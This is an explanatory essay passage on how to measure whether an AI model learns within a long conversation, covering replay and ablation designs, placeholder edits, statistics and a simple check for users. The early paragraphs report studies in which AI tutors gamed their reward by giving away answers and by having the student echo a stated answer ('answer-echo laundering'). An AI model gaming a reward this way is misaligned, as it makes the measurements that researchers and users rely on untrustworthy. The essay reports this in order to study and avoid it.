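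Macina and colleagues trained models to teach a small student model with fixed weights, and measured its learning differently from an earlier system. That system rewarded its tutor when the student solved the tutored problem with the tutor's words still in its context, so the tutor could most easily get the reward by telling the student the answer. Macina and colleagues instead tested the student on a new version of the problem and replaced everything the tutor wrote with "(hidden)", so that only the student's own writing could help it. In the two-by-two design, this amounts to comparing the version that has only the model's own work with a memoryless copy.

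With the researchers' best tutor, the student's normalised gain was 46% on the problem it had discussed and 29% on the new version. But even gains on the new version couldn't show whether the tutor had taught the student or given away the solution. When the researchers removed a separate penalty for giving away solutions, a small tutor did so in 61% of conversations instead of 31%, yet the student's gain fell only from 25% to 23%.

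Macina and colleagues' best tutor also stopped asking for independent work entirely. They attribute this to the reward, which covered only one problem at a time, whereas the benefits of gradually withdrawing help appear over several. A mathematician who wants a proof finished quickly has much the same reason to keep helping the AI.

### Objections to replay

The model's replies already contain the mathematician's ideas, such as the advice about small cases, so those ideas remain when the mathematician's messages are removed. Macina and colleagues saw a deliberate form of this during development, when tutors told the student an answer and asked it to repeat the answer in its own turn. They call this "answer-echo laundering".

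To fix this, the mathematician starts again from problem 1, sends only neutral messages, lets the model write every reply afresh, and then poses the transfer problem. If the model's own work is worth 8 points with the recorded replies and 1 point with the new ones, most of those 8 points came from the mathematician, whether through borrowed ideas or corrected mistakes. Regenerating the conversation takes far more effort than editing it, but only this version of the test removes the mathematician's influence from the model's work.

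Another objection is that deleting turns breaks the dialogue. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* avoids deletion for this reason and has the model redo a step instead. Replacing turns can be just as disruptive. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) replaced earlier replies in real chats with unrelated text, and in one case GPT-5.2 apologised because its replies had been "unrelated garbage text". A plain placeholder at least keeps the speakers alternating and isn't presented as an answer.

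The mathematician can also test whether the form of the edit matters by making it in two ways. On 264 conversations, Li and colleagues replaced each reply either with a single "Acknowledged" or with enough copies of the word to match the original length. Scores rose by 0.069 and 0.068 respectively, so length made no visible difference. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested six models that answer questions about videos. Deleting earlier replies raised accuracy in all six, but deletion also shifts the remaining text to new positions. The researchers therefore repeated the test on the five open-weight models, masking the replies so that everything else kept its original position. This also recovered part of the lost accuracy. Masking requires access to the model's internals, which companies don't give to users of their commercial models.

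The objection that a real user adapts is harder to answer. The recorded mathematician writes "your second step fails" whether or not the new second step fails, and Li and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own replays. A replay can estimate how this particular text affects the model's performance on new problems, but only live sessions can show how the day would have gone if the mathematician had not given the advice about small cases.

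The mathematician learns a good deal from 440 runs per condition, but only about one conversation with one person on one kind of problem. The effect can go in the opposite direction on other kinds of problems. When Li and colleagues replaced models' earlier replies, scores rose by 0.22 on tasks that involve calling software functions and fell by 0.13 on programming tasks. Ten transcripts with 44 runs each would be better evidence for a claim about long collaborations in general than one transcript with 440 runs.

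The company may also withdraw the model. This is a good reason to do the runs within weeks and publish the answers with the transcript, so that others can at least regrade them. An open-weight model avoids the problem, because anyone can keep a copy. A newer model would be a poor substitute, as in the published cases.

### What a user can find out in an afternoon

Most people won't run a model 1,760 times, but a useful check needs only a chat window and about twenty new problems with easily verified answers.

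The user writes the problems first, then poses each one twice, once in an empty conversation and once at the end of the old one. In the old conversation, they return to the same point before each problem so that the problems don't affect one another. They switch off any memory feature, which could load notes from the old conversation into the empty one. They send no hints and count only the first reply to each problem.

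Twenty problems are roughly enough to detect a gap as wide as the one between 20% and 62%. With ten problems, scores of eight and two are fairly good evidence, because a gap that wide in either direction would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the conversation made no difference. A gap as wide as seven against three would arise about 18% of the time, so it is little more than a reason to test further.

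In a third round, which takes another hour, the user gives the model each problem in an empty conversation, along with their best piece of advice, such as "try small cases first". If the model does about as well as it did at the end of the old conversation, that advice probably explains most of the gain.

The user can also check the transcript to see who first wrote down the strategy, and rate the strength of each hint, preferably before reading the model's reply. If the hints grew weaker while the problems stayed equally hard, that is some evidence that the model learned the strategy, though a memoryless copy might have managed with weak hints too. On the next real problem, the user can wait longer than usual before helping and see how far the model gets.
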